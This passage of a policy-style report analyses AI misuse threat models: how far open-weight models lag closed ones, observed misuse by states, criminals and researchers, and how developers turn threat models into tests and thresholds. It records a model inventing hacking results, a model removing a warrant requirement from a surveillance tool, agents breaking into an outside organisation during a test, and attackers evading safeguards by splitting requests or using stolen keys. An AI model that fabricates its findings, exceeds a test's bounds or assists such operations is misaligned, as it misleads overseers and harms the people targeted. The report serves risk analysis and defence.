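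Observers also disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling it part of the reason for that rapid progress. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thinks that distillation alone could not produce Kimi K3's results. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports his comment alongside one from the hardware analyst Dylan Patel, who credits a talented small team and strong research, and points out that Chinese companies can rent chips abroad. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that copying from Claude is clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it.

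Whether Chinese developers depend on distillation matters for early warning, because if they do, American companies could lengthen their lead by blocking it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, seems to expect this. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his argument that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves. GLM-5.3 is some evidence against a strong version of that view. Few outsiders could have copied from Mythos Preview, the strongest model, yet within five months Z.ai had an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind. Z.ai says it started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and trained it on longer and more varied tasks. Z.ai could still have learned a lot from other American models, so the case does not show that distillation was unimportant.

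### How far behind are open-weight models?

Analysts usually estimate the lag between closed and open-weight models by taking an open-weight model's score, finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, and counting the time between their releases. The results range from two to ten months.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
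| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Up to 7 months for the best open model |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best open model on 3 December | 3 months |

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the estimate of six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. The shortest estimate comes from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who works on language models. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises his method.

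The evidence is mixed on whether open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in other areas. CAISI found a smaller lag in cyber for GLM-5.2, which came out in June. It matched a closed model from February on cyber and one from December overall. The lag also depends on the type of test. AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on 70 short tasks but almost seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' full capabilities, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

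Public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can look up, tend to make open models' lag look shorter. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Models can learn the answers to public questions in training. Pogorelec reports that memorised code helped with many of the successes in one test of GLM-5.3.

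The lag also depends on when it is measured. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, it matched a closed model that was 64 days old. By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken Kimi, so Raschka's lag had grown to 93 days. It will grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, and then drop. Epoch AI's estimate of four months is an average over these rises and falls. Raschka's estimate also leaves out closed models that the public cannot use, such as restricted releases.

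Measuring the lag in months can also hide a growing difference in ability. The yaroslavvb chart in *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the lag shrinking from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months more recently. If closed models improve faster than they used to, three months may now cover as much progress as six once did. Epoch AI's figure of four months was equivalent to the large difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

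The most useful lag for a threat model is the lag in the capability that most limits the attacker. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 slightly beat Mythos 5 at finding software flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but did much worse at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). An attacker who is good at exploiting flaws but bad at finding them would therefore have no reason to wait for a better open-weight model, while one who already knows of a flaw but cannot exploit it would still gain a lot from waiting.

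### From lag to warning time

The lag is useful because closed models show what open-weight models will probably be able to do some months later. AISI calls the lag "preparation time". Defenders can use a closed model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have a similar model without safeguards.

Warning time is shorter than the lag because it starts only when somebody has a usable warning. Suppose, using invented durations, that a closed model crosses a capability threshold on the day of its release and an open-weight model crosses it six months (26 weeks) later. Testers need six weeks to establish that the closed model has crossed the threshold, officials and companies need four weeks to decide what to do, and patching the affected software takes 12 weeks. The table also shows the result for a lag of only 13 weeks, which is close to Raschka's figure.

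| | 26-week lag | 13-week lag | 13-week lag, testing done before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing after release | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 0 weeks |
| Warning time | 20 weeks | 7 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Decision and patching | 16 weeks | 16 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Time left over | 4 weeks | 9 weeks short | 3 weeks short |

Halving the lag cuts the warning time by almost two thirds, because testing still takes as long. Testing before release recovers six weeks, which is still not enough. If the parties had also agreed in advance that the test result would trigger patching, they would save the four weeks spent deciding and finish with a week to spare. A short lag is therefore a strong reason to settle the response beforehand.

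These numbers are close to the real case. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the 22 weeks of work in the example would have run slightly past that release. Anthropic avoided part of the delay by giving defenders access immediately. But somebody still has to repair each of the 10,000 vulnerabilities found and get the repair to users.

A published security fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit it until users install the update. AI has made this more dangerous. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped. The model produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. A slow update is a moderate risk until such a model is freely available. After that, users need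 to install every fix before attackers can exploit the flaw it reveals, so a week of patching is worth more before the open-weight model arrives than after.

The calculation also leaves out the time attackers need to prepare. They have to get the hardware running, learn what the model does well and choose targets, which gives defenders more time. A state could do this in days, while an inexperienced group might need months. Planners should not count on this delay, though, because someone more capable can package the model into a tool that needs little skill to use.

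The calculation would be different for biological weapons, because there is no equivalent of a software update that reaches everyone in 12 weeks. AISI also warns that its cyber results do not show how long the lag is in other fields.

### Where the lag gives no warning

The lag gives no protection against a state that has its own frontier models, because it measures only what companies publish, and they may have better models in-house. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 for at least two weeks before anyone could download it, and the Chinese government could in principle have used it then. A state can also get more out of existing models by adding its own data and tools. In June, the Chinese security company 360 said it had matched Mythos at finding vulnerabilities this way, only about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Someone tracking only open-weight releases would have missed this.

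Stealing a model also removes the lag, as does any reliable way to bypass a hosted model's safeguards. A bypass is easier to deal with than a theft, because the developer may see the misuse and can fix the flaw. A theft may go undetected until somebody uses the model.

Closed models also exist for weeks or months before release, when outside testers may not have seen them. If the developer tests a model during this period and shares the results, defenders get more warning before open-weight models catch up. If it does not share them, someone could steal the model before anyone outside the company knows what it can do.

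## What misuse by states and non-state actors has been observed?

Most of what the public knows about the misuse of AI comes from AI companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ investigators who look for malicious accounts, ban them and publish selected cases. These reports give outsiders their best check on a threat model, because they describe real attempts at misuse. But each company sees only part of the misuse, and each has an interest in how the public understands it.

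### From one extortionist to many kinds of attacker

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal personal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, and used Claude to help decide what to steal and how much to demand. Backups, which helped in the first section's example, don't protect against a threat to publish, so a threat model that covered only locked files would have led defenders to choose the wrong safeguard.

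In November 2025 Anthropic described a much larger operation by a Chinese state-linked group it calls GTG-1002. (GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's label for people it has caught abusing AI.) According to *The Large-Scale AI-Powered Cyberattack* (2025), a summary by the security company CYFIRMA, the group bypassed an AI coding tool's safeguards and used the tool to attack nearly thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. It broke into several. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

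By September 2026, Anthropic had found that every class of attacker it investigated used similar methods. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and novel, and says they are not typical.

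The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, and it cites their stronger safeguards as a reason. The safeguards may be part of the reason, but the access restrictions described in the previous section also gave the attackers little chance to use these models.

### Criminals and hacktivists

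The clearest case of one person doing a team's work is a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in spring 2026. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14. The hacktivist also built and published a search engine for stolen personal records that let anyone look up people connected with a political movement by name. Because the campaign lasted a month, had 42 targets and used purpose-built tools, it is arguably closer to OC3 on RAND's scale than to OC2, the usual level for a lone professional.

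Organised criminals used AI to carry out attacks faster. Anthropic banned several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to leak it. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, the attackers went from one stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

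Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, investigated a similar case. An attacker who was probably after money broke into a company's cloud systems, then used an AI coding tool to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in less than six hours.

Many of these attackers used AI through stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model and charge the use to the customer's account. A stolen key gives the attacker free computing power, makes them look like the legitimate customer, and can be sold. The hacktivist ran the whole campaign on stolen keys. According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, Mandiant handled several cases in 2026 in which criminals ran up AI charges on a victim's account. Some victims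 lost more than $100,000 in a day, and the worst losses reached $1 million.

A Russian-speaking criminal group stole keys from one AI company and then attacked about thirty others in roughly four days. Its stated goal was to gain access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

The fraud cases involve less technical skill but more victims. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human, and to pose as most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per person. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion chatbot, so Anthropic could not have recognised the fraud from any single conversation.

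### States and their contractors

The most capable actor in Anthropic's report is a Russian espionage group. Anthropic says its evidence fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that Western governments link to Russian foreign intelligence. The actor targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It stole a drone maker's vision software, more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority, and mail from at least eight organisations.

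The group's AI agents watched for signs that security products had detected its malware, and rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. Defenders have long relied on detection to slow intruders down, because building new tools takes time. If agents can rebuild a tool as soon as defenders spot it, detection delays the intruder much less. Anthropic says the attacker now has this advantage "at least in theory".

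A group in the Chinese city of Changsha is harder to classify as a state or non-state actor. Two of its members were undergraduates, and one was applying for jobs in offensive hacking. The group targeted about fifty organisations and ran automated searches for unknown software flaws, one of which found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic calls this espionage, and the automated systems did scout foreign governments. But the operators worked by hand only against victims inside China, which one would not expect of a state spying abroad.

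Google's reports also cover state groups, including a Chinese-linked one that tried to use Gemini, Google's model, to design an automated intrusion system. Google shut down the group's accounts while the group was still building the system. ynet's Hebrew article *גוגל*, about Google's September findings, reports that an Iranian group with probable ties to the Revolutionary Guards had moved from research and deceptive messages to developing attack tools.

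Several governments used AI mainly against their own citizens or critics abroad. One consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards on all three national phone networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes dossiers on individuals. Two Iranian units shared a central case-management system, and one claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. A Chinese office that monitors religious groups used Claude to do work that once took several teams of analysts. In another Chinese operation, someone who spoke no Arabic used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur fighters.

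The nine influence operations were less successful. Anthropic rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content confined to one community on one platform) to 6. Four operations scored 1 or 2, three scored 3, and one scored 4. The highest-scoring operation, a Russian one in the Central African Republic, already had a radio station. A French advertising agency used AI to write articles at almost no cost and published at least 8,913 of them in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but it had no audience and got little visible response.

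### Weapons and biology

Anthropic reported six cases of misuse involving conventional weapons, a subject it had not reported on before. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four of the groups developed weapons software or specifications, and the other two used Claude for procurement and intelligence gathering.

A Yemeni group working on guidance software for rockets and missiles ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code and another checking it. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. A team of Russian freelancers built software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and decide when to detonate without human approval. They tested it in simulation and on some real electronics. A Chinese defence researcher built a planning tool for attacks on air defences,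 and partway through the project changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

All the groups that were building weapons already had hardware and relevant expertise. Claude mostly helped them with software engineering, an area where a small programme is likely to be short of staff. The Yemeni test shows that this help doesn't guarantee a rocket will fly.

The five biological cases are harder to judge. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and says that the people involved were working scientists whom it does not accuse of intending harm. The cases differ a great deal in what Claude contributed:

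| Research | Claude's part | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Editing research documents | Blocked the original grant application; the platform's developers then arranged to send refused requests to other companies' models |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Mostly clerical help with analysis and planning, over several weeks | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
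| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| Animal venoms, for painkillers and other drugs | Building a database and a design system | Mostly allowed it |
| Redesign of toxins for a national programme | Research help and progress reports, which the researcher asked it to keep vague | Mostly allowed it |

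Anthropic concluded that state-linked researchers evade its access controls to do work that could serve either medicine or weapons, and that the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some news coverage went further than this evidence. Vicens and Baptista (2026) wrote in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* that Anthropic had broken up attempts to develop biological weapons.

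The cases show that a provider can learn little from the content of a request. The same grant application could come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme. Even the scientist writing it may not know which, since most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed their work was basic or defensive. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to verified users. Verification would help screen out unknown users, but a state could still get access through a genuine university scientist.

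### What the three companies agree on

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all describe attackers adding AI to what they already do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that they were fitting it into existing workflows instead of building new ones around it. One example was a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer mistakes. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) again described attackers combining models with websites and social media accounts. Anthropic says none of the cyber operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. Google described "a gradual maturation of tradecraft" the same month.

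They also agree that attackers move between models. OpenAI found a Chinese influence operator using more than one. Its full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), links one covert campaign to what OpenAI calls China's "cyber special operations". The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. A provider that bans such a customer may therefore remove only one part of the operation.

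In September 2026, Google and Anthropic gave different accounts of how far automation had gone. On 8 September, Google said it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets. Two days later, Anthropic described operations that ran for hours or days with minimal human supervision. The two statements are compatible if "fully" is taken literally, because Anthropic also says that people still chose targets, reviewed results and turned stolen data into money.

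Google's position then changed quickly. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) had described the first malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. The May 2026 edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), reported what Google believed was the first case of a criminal using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. By 16 November 2026, Google had found a system that discovered and exploited software flaws without human involvement. The system compared software before and after each security update to work out what had been fixed, NTN24 reports, and its operator seems to have been targeting French websites.

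Ament and colleagues had shown the same danger in their Firefox test. By Google's count, attacks on flaws that nobody had yet fixed rose much less at first, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, before jumping to 22 in August, though one month is too little to call a trend. Google also notes that the automated tools are easy to detect because they work quickly rather than covertly and leave recognisable traces. Defenders can use these traces for now, but Google expects the tools to become harder to detect.

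### How much did the AI contribute?

The sharpest dispute is over GTG-1002. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe that attackers could get so much more out of AI models than everyone else. Other critics objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces that defenders could check. Some security companies were more accepting. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* (2025) treats the case as proof that autonomous attacks have arrived, but it relies on Anthropic's internal analysis, and Palo Alto Networks sells defences against such attacks.

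Anthropic had already conceded part of the criticism in its November 2025 report. It wrote that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained working passwords when it had not. People had to check the results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is the share of the work that AI did. Even if it is right, it does not measure uplift, which is how much more the group achieved than it would have without AI. In an invented example, AI does 90 per cent of the work in an operation that breaks into five companies. The uplift is one company if the same people would have broken into four with ordinary tools, and five if they would have broken into none. Capable state hackers are probably nearer the first case and lone hacktivists nearer the second, so the same percentage could correspond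 to very different amounts of uplift.

Anthropic tries to assess uplift in speed, scale and depth by comparing what attackers did with its investigators' estimate of what they could have done without AI. For example, it says that campaigns like the hacktivist's would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier. This is plausible, but several groups also used publicly available attack software that organises the work of AI agents, and that software contributed to what they achieved. Anthropic adds that autonomy is not the same as harm, since a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

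### What the companies cannot see

The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that journalists repeat claims by Anthropic that nobody can verify. The complaint is true of some cases but not others.

| Case | Anthropic's attribution | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage | Consistent with reporting on Midnight Blizzard | Microsoft described the same method in July 2026 |
| Radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Directed by the Russian state | All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, supplied the tip and confirmed identities |
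| Profiling of people in Iran and the Gulf | Work by or for a commercial surveillance company | Journalists at Forbidden Stories described a closely matching product in 2023 |
| Recruitment of informants in Syria | Aligned with the Chinese government; probably a contractor, with low confidence | None cited |
| Biological research | Names and countries withheld | Outsiders cannot check |

Anthropic also published technical traces from its cyber cases, such as network addresses, that defenders can compare with their own records. Outsiders are least able to check the biological cases, which have the largest implications for policy. Anthropic has a fair reason for the secrecy, since naming scientists who may be innocent could endanger them.

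Attribution is becoming harder. Anthropic confirms that a skilful attack no longer points to a particular kind of attacker, and stolen keys make the activity look like somebody else's. The companies mostly rely on what users reveal about themselves, so investigators will identify careless people more often than careful ones. Iranian propagandists hid their location with foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their employers in conversation.

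Each provider also sees only its own service. Anthropic says it can no longer see influence operations once they go live, and that it saw little of the Yemeni weapons programme outside Claude. Usually nobody but the user can see how an open-weight model is used. The Malian surveillance system runs on local models, so banning the consultant did not stop it. The Chinese researcher with the Taiwan scenario ran a private model alongside Claude. ynet reports that a Chinese espionage group installs open-weight models in its victims' own cloud systems, where no AI company can monitor them. Investigators learned of these cases because the people involved also used a hosted model or broke into somebody's network, so anyone who did neither would be missing from the record.

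None of this evidence gives a rate of misuse. The closest to a count is Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. A summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), reports that 67.3% of these accounts, or about 560, had used AI to write malware or other attack tools. The banned accounts may not be representative of misuse that Anthropic didn't detect.

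A rise in detected cases would not prove that misuse was rising. If a company catches 20% of 2,000 malicious accounts one year and 40% of 2,000 the next, its bans double from 400 to 800 while misuse stays the same. Anthropic recently added systems for detecting weapons work, so it will probably report more weapons cases whether or not this kind of misuse increases.

Anthropic (2025) argued that its cases probably reflect how people misuse all frontier models. The overlap with Google's and OpenAI's findings supports this for hosted models but provides little evidence about open-weight ones. According to Cybersecurity Dive, John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters in September 2026 that we can now assume all threat actors use AI in some capacity. If so, analysts learn almost nothing from the fact that an attacker used AI, and it is more useful to ask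 what the attacker could do as a result.

### What earlier threat models got right and missed

Observed misuse supports dividing an attack into steps. Attackers used AI at every stage of the Cyber Kill Chain, and Anthropic considers this a bigger danger than AI's ability to write exploits. The cases also support the idea of a bottleneck, since AI supplied labour and software skills but operations stalled where they needed something else, such as an audience or a working rocket. In Anthropic's study of banned accounts, high-risk attackers stood out by how well they coordinated AI systems rather than by their technical skill. This supports Zhang's decision to treat skill with AI as a separate attribute.

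Threat models paid too little attention to stolen access. They usually rate attackers by what they can afford, and Google still describes the cost of premium models and computing power as one of the main barriers. But a criminal with somebody else's key can spend far more than their own budget. Zhang's tiers would place the hacktivist near the bottom for financial capacity, which would accurately reflect the hacktivist's own funds but understate what they could do with stolen access.

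They also concentrated on a few catastrophic outcomes. The thresholds that most frontier safety frameworks share do not cover a national surveillance system or a guided rocket. Anthropic's usage policy forbids both, but its safeguards were uneven. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, and refused less consistently when the user split the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. A threat model that covers only individual requests will miss this tactic.

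The biological cases also differ from the usual profile. Most of the published descriptions that Zhang collected are of someone who wants to do harm but lacks the knowledge. The people Anthropic found had the knowledge, worked for established institutions and may not have wanted to harm anyone.

The reports also show Russian, Chinese and Iranian operators using an American company's model, giving the company a detailed record of their activity. This complicates the expectation that states would avoid foreign models to protect their secrecy. The operators may have thought the better model was worth the risk. It may also be that more careful services already run their own copies, in which case the published cases cover only the careless ones, and a threat model based on them would underestimate the others.

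## How does a threat model become a test and a threshold?

A developer learns about real misuse only after releasing a model. To decide whether to release it, the developer has to turn a threat model into a test, choose a score that counts as dangerous, and decide what to do if the model reaches that score. A mistake in any of these choices affects the release decision, even if the score looks precise.

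### From the attacker to the response

The fraud ring from the first section can move stolen money but can barely break into a network. A developer worried about it starts by choosing an actor, in this case the ring, and an outcome, such as a company paying a ransom to recover its files. That outcome may be too small to count as severe harm, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If each victim lost $2 million (an invented figure), $200 billion in damage would require 100,000 victims. The developer should therefore worry about many such rings, even though a test can examine only one break-in at a time.

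The developer then maps the misuse route. The ring has to study the company, get in, spread through the network, lock the data and collect the money. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to state their assumptions here, such as which tools the attacker has and which weaknesses are in scope. Suppose the company has 500 employees, ordinary defences and some outdated software.

As in the first section, the ring's bottleneck is breaking in. If a ring could hack but not launder money, its bottleneck would be laundering, and the developer would learn little from even an excellent hacking test.

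A test should show whether a model could remove the bottleneck. For cyber, the Frontier Model Forum lists five abilities to check: planning an attack, finding a previously unknown flaw, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a well-defended target without human help. It recommends comparing the model with whatever else an attacker could use. This ring can get in through the outdated software, so it doesn't need to find new flaws. Planning and gaining wider access matter more on this route.

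Nobody can run the test on a real company, so the developer needs a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the harmful one. The task could be to reach a marked file deep inside a simulated network of the same size, with the same outdated software. Simulated networks usually have no defenders, and testers tell the model exactly what to look for, so the score may overstate what the model could do against a real company. The developer also has to seal the network off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the "Hugging Face incident", in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into another organisation's systems.

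The developer should choose the threshold score before running the test, because a high score is easy to explain away afterwards. If a hired professional succeeds 40% of the time, the developer might choose 40%, the point at which the model could replace the professional. OpenAI calls such scores "indicative thresholds".

Scoring rules can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge. The threshold was 80%, the score that the experts' most common answers earned. Astra scored 63% when refusals were counted as wrong and 90% when they were counted as right. OpenAI used the higher figure to avoid underestimating what the model knew.

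The last step is to attach a response. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends pairing two measurements: a key risk indicator, which is a measurable stand-in for the level of risk, and a key control indicator, which is a measurable stand-in for the strength of the safeguards. In the example, the rule might be that if the model reaches the file in 40% of runs, the developer will not release it until safeguards stop 99% of attempts to use it for break-ins. If the rule required the developer only to "add safeguards", almost any safeguard would satisfy it.

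### Three ways to stand in for an attacker

Developers use three main kinds of test, and each puts someone or something different in the attacker's place.

| | Automated test | Expert red-teaming | Controlled uplift trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plays the attacker | Software that gives the model fixed tasks | Specialists who try to get dangerous help from the model | Volunteers, some with the model and some without |
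| What it assumes | The attacker has the test's tools and budget, and adds no judgement of their own | The attacker is as skilled and inventive as the specialists | The attacker is as skilled, patient and motivated as the volunteers |
| What it can show | That the model can do a task, and how it compares with other models | Abilities and weaknesses that nobody thought to put in a test | How much the model adds to what people can do without it |
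| What it cannot show | What a person and a model could do together | How often an ordinary attacker would succeed | Small effects, or what a determined person would do over a longer period |

Automated tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they become less useful over time. Models may have seen the answers in training, and once every new model scores near the top, the scores no longer show which is more capable. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a program that runs code from web pages. A test can also reveal its answers by accident. One biology test was meant to hide how many of five candidate proteins worked, but early versions of a model inferred from the name of a setting that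 only one did. OpenAI has since retired that test.

Expert red-teamers adapt their tests to what the model does. OpenAI's specialists tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system, and Astra found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. This is strong evidence of what Astra can do in expert hands, but much weaker evidence of what it could do for the fraud ring, whose members might not know what to ask for. Zhang points out that the results depend heavily on who the testers are and what resources they have.

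Only an uplift trial measures uplift directly, because it has a control group. Zhang describes one from March 2026 in which novices with AI models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. For the ring, a developer would recruit people who understand fraud but not hacking, give half of them the model, and count how many in each half reach the marked file within a month.

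Uplift trials are slow and usually small, and a small trial can show a large difference by chance. Suppose 20 volunteers have the model and 20 do not, and four of those with it reach the file, against one of those without. The success rate is four times higher with the model, but if the same five people would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would put at least four of them in the group with the model about one time in six. A larger trial would settle whether the model helped, but recruiting for it would take longer. If open-weight models lag closed ones by four months, even a two-month trial would use up half of that time.

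OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and saves what it calls "deep dives", such as red-teaming and laboratory studies, for cases where it needs more evidence. The Frontier Model Forum says that one test will rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would.

### The attacker's means and the test conditions

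A model's test score depends on the test conditions, which testers should match to the attacker's profile. For the fraud ring, they might use an ordinary coding agent, publicly available attack software, a few thousand dollars of computing and a month. For a state intelligence service, they would have to retrain the model on specialist data, build custom tools and let experts step in when it gets stuck. The same model might look harmless in the first test and dangerous in the second because of the difference in elicitation, the effort that goes into getting a model's best performance.

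OpenAI tries to measure the high end of what attackers could achieve. It tests with the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses, and it adds retraining if it plans to publish the weights. Microsoft's framework says that developers should scale up their results to match the resources that actors would have. Zhang objects that such goals are hard to check when a company has not described its attackers. For example, it is unclear whether a model should count as capable if it succeeds at least once in five tries (pass@5) or at least once in a hundred (pass@100).

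If a model has probability *p* of succeeding on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, it might reach the marked file in 5% of runs, with each run costing $50.

| Budget | Runs | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 | 5% |
| $250 | 5 | 23% |
| $1,000 | 20 | 64% |
| $5,000 | 100 | Over 99% |

With a threshold of 40%, the model passes if the developer assumes the attacker has $250 and fails if the developer assumes $1,000, the most that RAND allows for an amateur (OC1) operation. Time also limits the number of runs. If each run takes six hours and the ring can manage only one at a time, it gets 28 runs in a week, for a 76% chance of success, and needs 25 days for all 100. A safe verdict also goes out of date as prices fall. If a run cost $5 instead of $50, the attacker with $250 could afford 50 runs and would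 succeed 92% of the time. Criminals who use stolen keys may not have to pay for runs at all.

This calculation works only if the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker knows when they have broken into a system. Someone who asks a model for a laboratory procedure 100 times gets 100 answers and may have no quick way to tell which five are right. Repeated tries therefore help an attacker more in hacking than in biology, where checking each answer could take weeks.

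The tries also have to be independent. Suppose the model always gets into the networks of one in twenty companies and never into the others. Its average success rate is still 5%, but trying the same company 100 times is no better than trying it once. A spy who needs one particular company's secrets would usually fail, but this would do little to stop the ring, which can move on to the next company. Failed attempts on a real network may also alert its defenders, making later tries less likely to work.

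The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. On OpenAI's set of requests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker's tries were independent and each had the remaining 8.5% chance of working, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of ten tries would work. OpenAI has further layers of protection, and each failed try gives it another chance to notice the attacker and close the account. Even so, a per-request refusal rate can make a model seem safer than it is. A separate OpenAI test is closer to what a persistent attacker would do. Automated attackers adapt over several messages, and Astra passes only if it resists every attempt within a given budget.

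### How five companies set their cyber thresholds

Suppose a new model reaches the marked file in half of its runs, with no human help and without discovering any new flaws. The table applies five companies' thresholds to that result. Where a company has several levels, the table shows the one nearest to the example.

| Company | Threshold, in brief | Date of wording | Does the example cross it? |
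|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | Removes limits on the scale of attacks, by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | April 2025 | Only if a partly outdated network counts as reasonably hardened |
| Anthropic | Greatly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | January 2026 | Unclear, since the attack is destructive but not very sophisticated |
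| Google DeepMind (Cyber uplift level 1) | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | September 2025 | Only if enough attackers would use it |
| Microsoft (High) | Gives a low-to-medium-skilled actor meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | February 2025 | Probably |
| Meta (Cyber 1) | Automatically breaks into a company-sized network that follows best practice | 2025 | No, because the network is out of date |

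Zhang found that the OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft documents were still in force in April 2026, and OpenAI applied its document in September. Anthropic and Meta have revised their policies since the versions quoted in the table. Meta's April 2026 version still refers to flaws that human experts would need a month or more to find.

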